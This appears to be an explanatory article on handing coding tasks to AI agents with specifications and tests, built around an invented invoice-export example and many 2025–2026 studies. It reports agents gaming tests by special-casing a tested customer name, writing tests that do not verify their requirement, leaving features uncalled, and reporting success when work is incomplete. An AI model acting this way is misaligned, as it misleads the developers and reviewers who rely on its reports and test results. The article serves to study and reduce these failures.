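# Delegating coding to language models with specifications and tests: missed requirements, duplicated code and tests that do not verify

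## What is handed to a coding agent and what comes back

A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task over many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. People usually give it a written description of the software they want and a set of automated tests. They then leave it to work, sometimes for hours, and judge the result mostly by whether the tests pass.

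With current models this often produces good software, but it also goes wrong in ways that passing tests don't reveal. Programmers and researchers have documented four of these: the agent leaves out something the description required, duplicates code the project already had, converts data from one form to another for no reason, or shapes code or tests so that the tests pass without showing that the software works. All four can go unnoticed because what a person wants, what they write down and what the tests check are never quite the same.

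### One task from start to finish

In an invented example, a small firm runs a web application for sending invoices. Its office manager wants to download invoices as a CSV file, a plain-text table with one row per line and commas between the columns, which any spreadsheet program can open. A developer at the firm asks a coding agent to add this feature.

She starts with a specification, the written description of what the software must do. Hers contains six requirements, a requirement being one statement that the finished software either meets or does not:

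1. An Export button on the invoice page downloads a CSV file.
2. The file has one row for each invoice that matches the filter set on the page.
3. Dates have the form 2026-12-05.
4. Any field that contains a comma or a quotation mark stands inside quotation marks, so that the columns stay aligned.
5. A user without the "accounts" permission gets an error message and no file.
6. Every export leaves an entry in the audit log, with the user's name and the time.

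Some teams add acceptance criteria, which each describe a concrete situation and its required outcome precisely enough that two people checking the software should reach the same verdict. A criterion for requirement 5 might read, "Given a user without the accounts permission, when that user presses Export, then the application shows an error and sends no file."

The agent also gets access to the repository, which holds all the project's code and its history. The repository already contains much of what the export needs, including a function that turns a stored amount into text with the right rounding and currency sign.

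The developer then writes four tests, one each for requirements 1 to 4. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare what happens with what should happen. Her test for requirement 4 is a unit test, which runs one small piece of code by itself. It passes the customer name "Smith, Jones & Co." to the function that writes a row and checks the resulting text. Her test for requirement 2 is an end-to-end test, which operates the whole application the way a user would. It opens the page, sets a filter, presses Export and compares the downloaded file with a correct copy she has stored. Tests for permissions and the audit log need more setup, so she leaves them for later.

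These four are visible tests, because the agent can run them, or at least see their results, while it works. The developer has no held-out tests, which check the same specification but are never shown to the agent and are run afterwards only to judge the result.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the program around it that gives it tools, instructions and a loop to work in. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls this a "scaffold", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, among the scaffolds METR chooses from. On each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the specification and a record of the work so far. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the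 record for the next turn.

In the export task, the agent would search the repository for the invoice page, read it, write new code and run the four tests. If two failed, it would read the error messages, edit the code and run the tests again. If the dates were in the wrong format, the agent would see an error message on every run until it fixed them. But it would see no error for a missing audit entry, because none of the tests check for one.

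Eventually the model stops sending requests and sends a closing report that the export is finished as specified and all four tests pass. The agent's work then goes into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a reviewer accepts, sends back or rejects. The reviewer sees the changed lines, the closing report and a green mark next to the tests, but the report and the green mark would look just as encouraging if the audit log did not work.

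### Three sets that do not coincide

Laid side by side, the written requirements, the tested ones and the things the firm wants look like this:

| Property of the export | Written? | Tested? | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export button downloads a file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rows match the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates as 2026-12-05 | Yes | Yes | No: the accountant's program reads only 05/12/2026 |
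| Quotation marks around awkward fields | Yes | One name with a comma | Yes |
| No file without the permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entry in the audit log | Yes | No | Yes |
| Columns in one particular order | No | Yes, by accident | Nobody minds |
| One rounding rule for page and file | No | No | Yes |

None of the three sets includes everything in another. The tests check the column order only because the stored copy of the file happens to have one. The date format is in both the specification and the tests, but the firm will still have to change it.

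A missed requirement can go unnoticed when it is in the specification but no test checks it. For example, if the agent never writes the audit entry, the tests still pass, even though requirement 6 has the same standing in the specification as the other five. A reviewer who checks the code against each requirement will find the omission, but one who only looks at whether the tests passed won't.

Code written to pass a test may not meet the requirement, because the test may check only some of the cases the requirement covers. Requirement 4 covers every possible field, but its test uses only one customer, "Smith, Jones & Co." Code that adds quotation marks only where there is a comma will pass, then produce a broken row for a customer called The "Old Mill" Bakery. That could be an ordinary oversight, but code that looks for the exact name "Smith, Jones & Co." and treats it specially could not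 be. Special-casing the name is an instance of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what it was meant to measure. A held-out test with a few other names would expose both problems.

The agent can also create the same gap if the developer asks it to write the missing tests. A test for requirement 5 might call the export as an unauthorised user and check only that the application didn't crash. The agent can then truthfully report five passing tests, even though the fifth doesn't verify its requirement.

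Professional evaluators also check whether a pass is genuine. METR runs a model on each task six times independently, which comes to around a thousand runs for one model. It searches those runs for reward hacks using language models, keyword searches and manual review. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. A developer with four tests and one pull request rarely has comparable checks.

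The last row of the table covers duplicated code. The repository already has a function that formats amounts, and the agent writes a second one that currently gives identical results. The code can still meet all six written requirements and pass all four tests. A year later, the firm changes its rounding rule, someone edits only one of the two functions, and the invoice page and the exported file begin to disagree. The developer never wrote "use the existing function" because she would expect a colleague to look for it.

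The table has no row for needless transformation, because nobody wrote it down, tested for it or wanted it. Suppose the application stores amounts as whole cents, and the agent's code converts them to decimal numbers, then to text, back to numbers and to text again before writing the file. The output is the same as it would be with a direct conversion, so tests that compare outputs cannot detect the extra steps. But everyone who later reads the code has to work out what those steps are for, and each conversion could introduce a rounding error.

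The wrong date format is a different kind of problem, because the agent did exactly what the developer wrote and a test confirmed it. Comparing the code with the specification won't reveal the error. Finding it requires someone who knows the accountant's program.

### How specifications came back in 2025

Until the middle of 2025, much of the excitement was about "vibe coding", a looser style of work with no specification apart from the developer's conversation with an AI assistant. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025) describes a developer telling the assistant in conversational English what to build, then working alongside it or letting it do most of the work.

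Building software prompt by prompt was quick but held up badly as projects grew. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Software Engineering Radio in 2026 that when his colleagues worked this way and asked for a new feature, the agent would undo parts of what it had built before, as if it no longer had the earlier requirements. Brooker compared writing the requirements down and keeping them at hand to having a map instead of turn-by-turn directions.

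Three products built on that idea appeared within about ten weeks. AWS previewed Kiro, a programming environment, on 14 July 2025. GitHub released its free Spec Kit in September (Sawers, 2025, *A look at Spec Kit, GitHub's spec-driven software development toolkit*), and the start-up Tessl followed on 16 September. Their makers call the approach spec-driven development, in which the agent plans and codes from a structured specification written first.

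*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) sorts the practices under this label by what happens to the specification after the task is done. In "spec-first" work, a team writes a specification for the task at hand and may then drop it. In "spec-anchored" work, the team keeps it and edits it whenever the feature changes. In "spec-as-source" work, people edit only the specification, never the code. Böckeler, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, judged Kiro and Spec Kit to be spec-first in practice, while Tessl aimed to go further. She also separates specifications from the general files that accompany every task in a repository, such as coding rules and a description of the architecture. An instruction to reuse the existing amount function would fit in one of those files.

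Kiro can start from a single sentence, such as "Add a review system for products", the example in Swaminathan and Singh's *Introducing Kiro*. It expands the prompt into user stories with acceptance criteria, including edge cases, then writes a technical design based on the existing code, and finally a list of tasks. Each task links to numbered requirements and includes details such as which tests to write. Spec Kit has four phases (specify, plan, tasks, implement), and a person is supposed to check the output of each before the agent goes on. Tessl's *Spec-driven development* describes a specification as a text file of requirements with links to the unit tests that verify them.

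For the invoice export, these features would address different gaps. Kiro's expansion of a short prompt could include things the developer wanted but hadn't written. Tessl's links would make it obvious that requirements 5 and 6 have no test. Brooker emphasizes using the same specification to build both the code and the tests, using property-based testing for the tests. The developer takes a general statement from the specification, and a tool checks it against hundreds or even millions of generated cases. His example is a database driver, where every attempt to connect must contain an authorization token. For the export, the property might be that any customer name, whatever characters it contains, comes back unchanged when a program reads the file. Testing this property would soon expose the problem with the Old Mill Bakery's name.

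GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* attributes earlier failures more to how people instructed agents than to the agents' ability to code, and predicts less guessing once the instructions are clear. Podjarny (2025), in *Announcing Tessl's Products to Unlock the Power of Agents*, complains of agents "claiming success when they're clearly not done". He says Tessl's tools will help make agents reliable, expose misunderstood requirements and stop agents from constantly rebuilding what already exists. These posts promote the companies' own products, and none of the three companies' posts reports a measurement. Böckeler, who tried the tools, still saw agents ignore instructions. GitHub's post also says developers must verify the work as well as steer the agent.

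### How capable the agents are in late 2026

The agents described here are capable programmers. METR usually measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks as of January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours.

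On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since five hours in January, doubling at that pace, comes to about 35 hours by late November.

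An agent with an even chance of success on average may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it had an even chance of success, was a little over two hours. When METR gave it tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third of them and always failed on another third. Running it again after a failure would have helped with only some of the rest.

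Agents do less well on the real work people delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed its staff's research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23% to 46%. Agents may have completed some of the other tasks with help, but 35% on a day's work is well below what a week-long horizon would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on real tasks from its own office, including the two that lead its capability index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

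Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Part of it probably comes from the scoring. The software tasks behind METR's established measure are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the answer. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole work. For the invoice export, the automatic score comes from four tests, while the audit log, the second rounding function and the pointless conversions count only in a score of the whole work.

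A current agent would probably finish the export in minutes and get most of it right, so the reviewer is looking for a small omission in code that otherwise works. Longer tasks give the reviewer more to check. If a third of the requirements have no test, the reviewer has to check two by hand for the export and 50 for a week-long task with 150 requirements.

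## Writing the specification: how much detail, and in what form

Instead of writing six numbered requirements for the invoice export, the developer could have asked for a CSV download in one sentence and corrected the result. If the firm had been replacing an older billing program that already exported invoices, she could have given the agent that program and asked for the same behaviour.

A short brief takes a minute to write, but most of the work comes later, when someone has to check each attempt and explain what is wrong. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly bases the choice of how much detail to write on total effort, because a person will have to judge by eye, perhaps several times, whatever the specification leaves out. For a small task, its author suggests a goal, a few examples, a note of what is out of scope and clear acceptance criteria. For exploratory work, where nobody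 yet knows what a good result looks like, the author advises fixing only the boundaries, such as what must never happen and which decisions stay with a person.

Numbered criteria are most useful for predictable work that is easy to test, such as a data export. The developer can attach a test to each criterion and check them off one by one.

Anyone can run a reference program to see how it handles cases that nobody thought to write down. Its outputs also serve as the expected results for tests, as in the Angular port discussed later. But its accidental behaviour can be mistaken for a requirement. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), the reference program happened to accept passwords made of unencodable characters. The specification left this open, but tests that required programs to accept such passwords counted as valid and blocked two correct programs. The column order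 in the developer's stored CSV file was also accidental but looked like a requirement.

### Trials of the spec-driven tools

Böckeler tried the tools Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which is hard to test. She tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature for an existing dashboard and never finished the implementation. The tool had written many files that repeated each other and the existing code, and she would rather have reviewed code than those files. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time it took to run Spec Kit and review its output.

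The extra text did not make the agent reliable either. During planning, Spec Kit researched the project and correctly described classes that already existed. The agent then treated those descriptions as new requirements and generated the classes again. In other cases it took one of the project's general rules too far.

A developer at the software consultancy Scott Logic timed a similar trial in late 2025. The developer removed a feature of about 1,000 lines from a hobby application for go-kart racing, then rebuilt it twice, first in two steps with Spec Kit and then with ordinary prompting.

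| | Spec Kit, step 1 | Spec Kit, step 2 | Ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Lines of code | 689 | about 300 | about 1,000 |
| Lines of specification and plans | 2,577 | 2,262 | 0 |
| Human review and testing | 3.5 hours | about 2 hours | 24 minutes |

Spec Kit took about six and a half hours, and ordinary prompting took about half an hour. Two of the Spec Kit hours went on planning documents that the developer perhaps didn't need to read, but even excluding those two hours, Spec Kit took about eight times as long. One planning document described a single module in 444 lines, roughly four times the length of the module.

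The Spec Kit version also had a bug in which one form never loaded its list of circuits from the database. Böckeler had called Spec Kit spec-first, but Scott Logic's developer classed it as spec-as-source, based on Spec Kit's own documentation. On that view, the fix should have begun with the specification, but nothing in the specification was wrong. The developer pasted the error message into the chat, and the agent fixed the bug.

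This trial probably shows spec-driven development at its worst. The developer had already built the feature once, so writing the specification could not reveal much about what the feature should do. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and studied online discussions and 266 public repositories. They found that people tended to save specifications for larger work, and most skipped them for small tasks and bug fixes. One team that compared the two approaches reported that specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote that they "couldn't prove it improved the code."

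Agarwal and colleagues also found that most people who used the tools rather than made them read their specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. That saves hours, but if an agent drafted the specification, it is possible that no person decided what the software should do.

### Whether a detailed specification is already code

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that these documents have to be long. An agent can reliably produce the right program only if the document settles every choice that matters, and settling those choices takes as much precision as programming. The document therefore turns into code, or into English so structured that it works like code, and writing it saves no labour.

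Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that coordinates coding agents. OpenAI published a specification for it and invited readers to have an agent build it in any language. The specification lists database fields with their types and gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed task. Parts of it are pseudocode, which looks like a program but is meant for people to read. The specification is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs. After those were fixed, it ran but made no progress on a test task, which was to create an empty repository.

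Böckeler saw something similar on a small scale with Tessl. She generated code several times from the same specification, got different code, and had to make the specification more and more specific to get repeatable results.

A short specification can be enough for a simple program. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent, covering its command-line options, error handling and tool-calling loop. He told Claude Code to implement the specification in a single Python file, and it produced a working agent without manual edits. He then gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, and it produced another working agent.

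So a short document can be enough, at least for some programs. The difference probably lies in whether the author needs particular details. A simple coding agent is a familiar kind of program, so a model can fill most gaps with conventional choices. Monperrus advises treating anything the specification omits as intentionally undefined, and he checked both agents by hand against the same 926 words, so a choice those words left open could not count as an error. Symphony has specific fields and retry delays that a model could not guess. Gonzalez's argument holds for software whose details matter individually, but not where the author would accept any conventional choice. The failed build is weaker evidence, since it was a single attempt with an early-2026 agent, and a newer one might do better from the same text.

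Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that a full mathematical specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The article favours precision in selected places, through property-based tests and through types, which are rules about what kind of value a piece of code may handle. If the invoice application had a type for amounts that allowed only whole cents, the compiler could reject code that passed a decimal number instead.

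Monperrus suggests keeping a specification under 1,500 words and describing only inputs, outputs and conditions. A sentence that names a library or a data structure is probably too detailed. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in the repositories they studied contain implementation detail. The people they interviewed added it when they doubted the agent's ability, or when the agent couldn't have known something, such as how an internal system reports errors.

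The second reason is good, but the detail goes out of date. Suppose a specification sets user sessions to expire after 30 minutes, and the team later changes the code to 60 without updating the specification. An agent that later reads both will find that they conflict. The O'Reilly piece recommends deleting the parts of a specification that restate finished code and keeping what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety limits.

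### Requirements nobody wrote down

If a model fills gaps with the usual answer, the developer needs to know when that answer will be the one she wants. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, tested this on 49 small programming problems. They removed some of the constraints from each problem's description and turned the removed constraints into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem, working from the shortened description and one visible test. For each problem, the researchers then calculated:

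Intent violation rate = solutions that pass the visible test but fail a hidden one ÷ all solutions that pass the visible test

Solutions met the unstated constraints at an average rate of 54.5% for Claude and 63.5% for GPT-4.1. On most problems, though, either all of a model's solutions met them or none did. This was true of 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1.

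One description called for the unique elements of a list. The hidden test required them in ascending order, and for both models, every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. Another description called for the prime factors of a number, and the hidden test again required ascending order. All ten solutions met this requirement because the usual method of factoring finds the small factors first.

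The averages are a poor guide to everyday work because the researchers chose what to remove. One problem required swapping upper and lower case, and the hidden constraint was that a string with no letters should be returned reversed. A human programmer would not have guessed that either. The all-or-nothing pattern is more useful, although the study had only five solutions per problem and used models that are no longer the strongest. It suggests that running the same model again will usually produce the same guess, so five matching results don't show that the guess was right.

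For the export, the developer doesn't need to say that each column should have a heading, since nearly any programmer or model would add one. She should write down whatever departs from the usual, like the date format the accountant's program reads.

### What controlled experiments found

Asking people to think of such things seems to help. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people each used ChatGPT-4o to complete one of two Python tasks, such as suggesting free meeting times from a day's calendar. One group prompted however they liked. A second group first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also asked for invariants (properties that must hold on every run), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid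 results.

The first group's programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests, compared with 19.7 for the second group and 11.4 for the third. The basic template cut failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. The templates also changed how people judged their own code. After the initial task, the first group overestimated its pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while the third underestimated it by 22. Underestimating is safer when deciding how carefully to review code.

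The groups differed greatly in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant in a statistical model that adjusted for the task, after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 24 people in the third group passed every test. ChatGPT-4o is also an old chat model, not an agent that can search a repository. Acceptance criteria were associated with more failures, but this is no reason to drop them. The longer template, as printed, has no field for them, so their presence may only indicate that a person had the shorter template.

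Results are less encouraging for the general files that accompany every task in a repository, such as AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by more than 20%. Overviews of the project did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

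Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs with newer models. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without one and 57% with one. The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, but in the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again.

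Agents did follow the files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that when the file mentioned uv, a Python tool, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and that they almost never used it otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, and Claude ran it less often. So agents would probably also follow an instruction to reuse the existing function for formatting amounts. Neither experiment would have detected the benefit, though, because both measured success by whether tests passed.

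Other work also suggests that a longer specification is not necessarily a better one. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines and Gemini one of about 193 for a software migration, and the longer one did not consistently lead to better programs. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes cases where models found the right solution after part of the problem description was removed or softened, because a particular word, name or constraint had been leading them to a wrong one. *WiseSpec* (2026) reports that its system of agents, which work from requirements, solved 2% to 29% more tasks than existing coding agents on three sets of real programming problems.

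Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come mostly from the developer working out what she wants, and less from the agent having the document. This would fit much of the evidence above. To test it, they propose comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one but withhold it, and developers who write none.

### Testing the specification before coding starts

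A developer can have agents do most of the work of finding gaps in a specification before any code depends on it. She can start by giving only the specification to an agent in a fresh session and asking it to write tests and list every question whose answer it had to guess.

Sion and April tried this on three small services. Agents working from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In one service, Sion and April had deliberately left five points open, including whether a payment request could carry an empty idempotency key, the label that stops a retried payment from going through twice. The agent working from the specification alone raised this point in three of five runs. The agent that wrote the program never did, and neither did a checking agent that could see the code from the start. No agent asked whether an administrator could read everyone's documents,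 so a short list of questions doesn't mean the specification is complete.

Next, two agents implement the specification separately, without seeing each other's work, and a script runs both programs on the same inputs and lists the differences. Monperrus recommends this check. For the invoice export, it might turn up the following:

- When no invoices match the filter, one program downloads a file with only column headings and the other shows a message.
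- One program records refused attempts in the audit log. The other doesn't, because a refused attempt is arguably not an export.
- A customer's name contains a line break. One program puts quotation marks around it. The other follows requirement 4 literally, which mentions only commas and quotation marks, and produces a broken row.

For each difference between the two programs, the developer looks for a sentence in the specification that settles it. If she finds one, a program has a bug, which doesn't matter yet because both are disposable. If she doesn't, she decides what should happen and adds a sentence, or notes that either behaviour is fine.

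Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, found gaps in a specification by building five versions of a drawing program from it. In two versions, dragging a green colour's saturation down to zero and back up produced red, while two others restored the green. The specification hadn't covered this case, so Hickey added a rule. Most such gaps appeared once there was a second version, and a third revealed some subtler ones. Comparing versions also works on established software. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), language models looked for gaps in the specifications of six network protocols. Testing those gaps on two existing implementations revealed 60 cases in which the two behaved differently.

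Agreement between two programs is much weaker evidence than disagreement. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written programs for the same specification on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. They traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two agents can misread a sentence in the same way, and their programs will then agree.

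Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models were less alike than programs from the same model, but they still failed together far more often than chance would predict. The second model should be about as capable as the first. When Sion and April used a checking agent from another company, it found fewer faults than the first company's agent and raised neither of the open questions that the first agent had raised.

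The comparison can't reveal a requirement that is clear but wrong, such as the date format. The accountant could find that error in a minute by trying to open either file.

Finally, the O'Reilly essay suggests having another agent look for flaws in the specification, including ways to meet every written criterion while defeating its purpose. The essay doesn't measure how well this works. It probably works better if the agent must describe a specific program, since the developer can judge that faster than a list of general worries. For the export, the agent might describe a page that sends every invoice in the database to the user's browser and filters them there. The downloaded file would have exactly the right rows, but anyone who opened the browser's developer tools could read the other invoices. The developer would then add a requirement that the server must not send invoices the user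 has no right to see. Onagh and Nayebi's longer template asked for prohibitions of this kind.

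## Requirements that are written down and still missed

Suppose the developer has closed every gap she could find in her specification. The agent delivers the export and the four tests pass, but pressing Export leaves no entry in the audit log, although requirement 6 plainly calls for one. Several different things could have happened:

- The agent never read requirement 6, or read it at the start and lost track of it.
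- The agent wrote a function that adds an audit entry, but no other code calls it.
- The agent planned to write an entry, then decided that the web server's ordinary log of page requests was close enough to an audit log.
- The agent wrote the entry correctly, then deleted it while restructuring the code for a later request.

The firm's records are missing the same information in each case, but the remedies differ. Repeating the requirement may help an agent that lost track of it, but probably won't help one that still has the requirement in its context and has already judged that its code satisfies it.

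### How small miss rates add up

If an agent meets each requirement with probability p, and one miss makes another neither more nor less likely, then for n requirements:

Chance of meeting all of them = pⁿ

| Number of requirements | 98% each | 99.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (the export) | 89% | 97% |
| 40 | 45% | 82% |
| 150 (a week-long task) | 5% | 47% |

If misses were independent, an agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.7% of the time to deliver all 40 in nine out of ten attempts. Real misses may cluster in a few bad deliveries, which would leave more of the others complete. Either way, an agent that meets 98% of its requirements misses an average of 0.8 out of every 40.

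The formula also treats p as fixed, but p seems to fall as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, such as a required first word or a list of words to avoid, and checked every rule with a program. Claude Sonnet 5 met all the rules in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The 94% implies a success rate of about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, Sonnet would have met all 40 rules in about 77% of essays. The extra rules were easier on average than the first ten, so harder rules can't explain the drop.

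A coding task with 150 requirements may still be feasible despite the collapse at 80 rules in essays, because a coding agent can take requirements one at a time and run the program in between, whereas an essay has to satisfy all its rules in one piece of text. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models in a setting closer to ordinary programming. Each of its 60 coding tasks had 25 to 35 rules, spread across sources of instructions such as the user's request, project files and tool descriptions. The models followed between 72% and 86% of the rules that applied.

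Every model did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that went against models' default behavior. Some of the apparent compliance is therefore just what the models would have done anyway. In the export, a model would probably put quotation marks around fields that need them without being told, so requirement 4 is less likely to be missed than a rule unique to this firm.

The absolute percentages in *Harness-IF* are rough, because another language model judged compliance with most of the rules, and in an earlier audit people agreed with such verdicts only 69% of the time. Model judges can be much too generous. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten writing instructions at once. A model judge passed 66% of the answers as meeting all ten, while a program that checked the same instructions passed 21%. The paper also tested short Python programs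 with up to six style rules. As with the writing instructions, the models followed most individual rules but met the whole set less often as it grew. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

Most failures seem to be omissions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, a 2025 test in which a model had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and the errors at that level were mainly words left out. In *Harness-IF*, 77% of failures were on rules that required an action, but this was mostly because such rules were more common. Agents broke them 24% of the time, compared with 21% for rules that forbade or limited something.

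### Instructions the agent never opened or lost track of

An agent can miss a written rule because it never opens the file that contains it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 programming tasks from 49 open-source projects with written rules for AI-generated contributions. Some rules required contributors to disclose the use of AI or run certain checks, and others banned AI contributions altogether. In 347 runs, the harness didn't load the relevant file automatically, and agents opened it in only 12 of them. Of the 248 violations in those 347 runs, 242 occurred when the agent hadn't opened the file.

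Putting a rule where the agent would certainly see it improved compliance with some rules. When Yang and colleagues quoted the disclosure rule in the file that loads at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed in 77% of runs, up from 37%. Quoting the rule about running checks made almost no difference to any of the agents. With the ban on AI contributions quoted word for word, three of the four agents still never declined the work, and GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs. So a developer shouldn't assume that an agent will follow a rule just because the agent has seen it.

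Even when instruction files load automatically, agents follow them unevenly in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories, along with the instruction files in force at the time. They turned individual instructions into scripts that could check a commit. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. If a team has a few months of agent commits, checking a handful of them against each instruction should show which instructions need a stronger mechanism than a sentence in a file.

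Models also lose track of requirements in long sessions. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns. The share that models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by 22 points on average, so part of the problem was finding instructions scattered through the conversation. Current models handle long inputs better, but repeating six numbered requirements before the agent finishes takes almost no effort.

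### Features that exist but do no work

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written requirement and a few example cases for each software product, then ran the finished product on cases the agents had not seen. The products were themselves AI agents, for jobs such as translating scientific documents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent had to add features to an existing product.

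Of the 33 deliveries that added features, 28 left some of those features missing, never called or only partly implemented. One delivery for OpenWiki, a documentation tool, started and finished normally on every unseen case but left four of its five required kinds of output empty. *AgentSWE* calls such code a "hollow runtime" because it reads as complete but does no work when it runs.

Hollow code is hard to spot by reading. For the ten tasks in which agents built a product from scratch, a language model also graded the source code without running it. Excluding the weakest of the five models, the average code score was 44.2 for products that scored zero in use and 45.8 for those that scored above zero. In the export example, a reviewer who reads the audit function will find nothing wrong with it. To find the fault, she has to notice that the code behind the Export button never calls the function,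 or press the button and check the log.

These tasks were unusually demanding, and the best models averaged 19 points out of 100 on building a product and 32 on extending one. Some deliveries failed because the agent had fitted them to the example cases, which is a problem with the choice of tests. Similar failures also occur in more ordinary work. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on FeatureLoop, which contains 61 feature requests for 34 existing projects. They examined every failed run and found that in 75% of them, the agent had either skipped the path a user would take through the software or checked a stand-in for it. For example, an agent might write a test for an internal routine and see it pass while the live application still used the old code.

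### Specification satisficing

In the cases so far, the agent may never have thought about how to meet the requirement. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied agents that did think of a way to meet it, and then built something else. They call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough. It has three conditions:

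1. The agent considers an implementation that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. The agent commits to another implementation it has considered, which does not meet the requirement as stated.
3. The agent accepts this second implementation, meaning that it does meet the requirement under the agent's own premises.

An agent's premises are what it has taken from the task description and what it has concluded while working. The second and third conditions can both hold only if the agent has at least one premise that the description doesn't support. Wang and Zhang call these unsupported premises the agent's reason.

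Specification satisficing differs from reward hacking, where an agent aims at a signal it can observe, such as a test result. A satisficing agent can't see whether its choice will pass.

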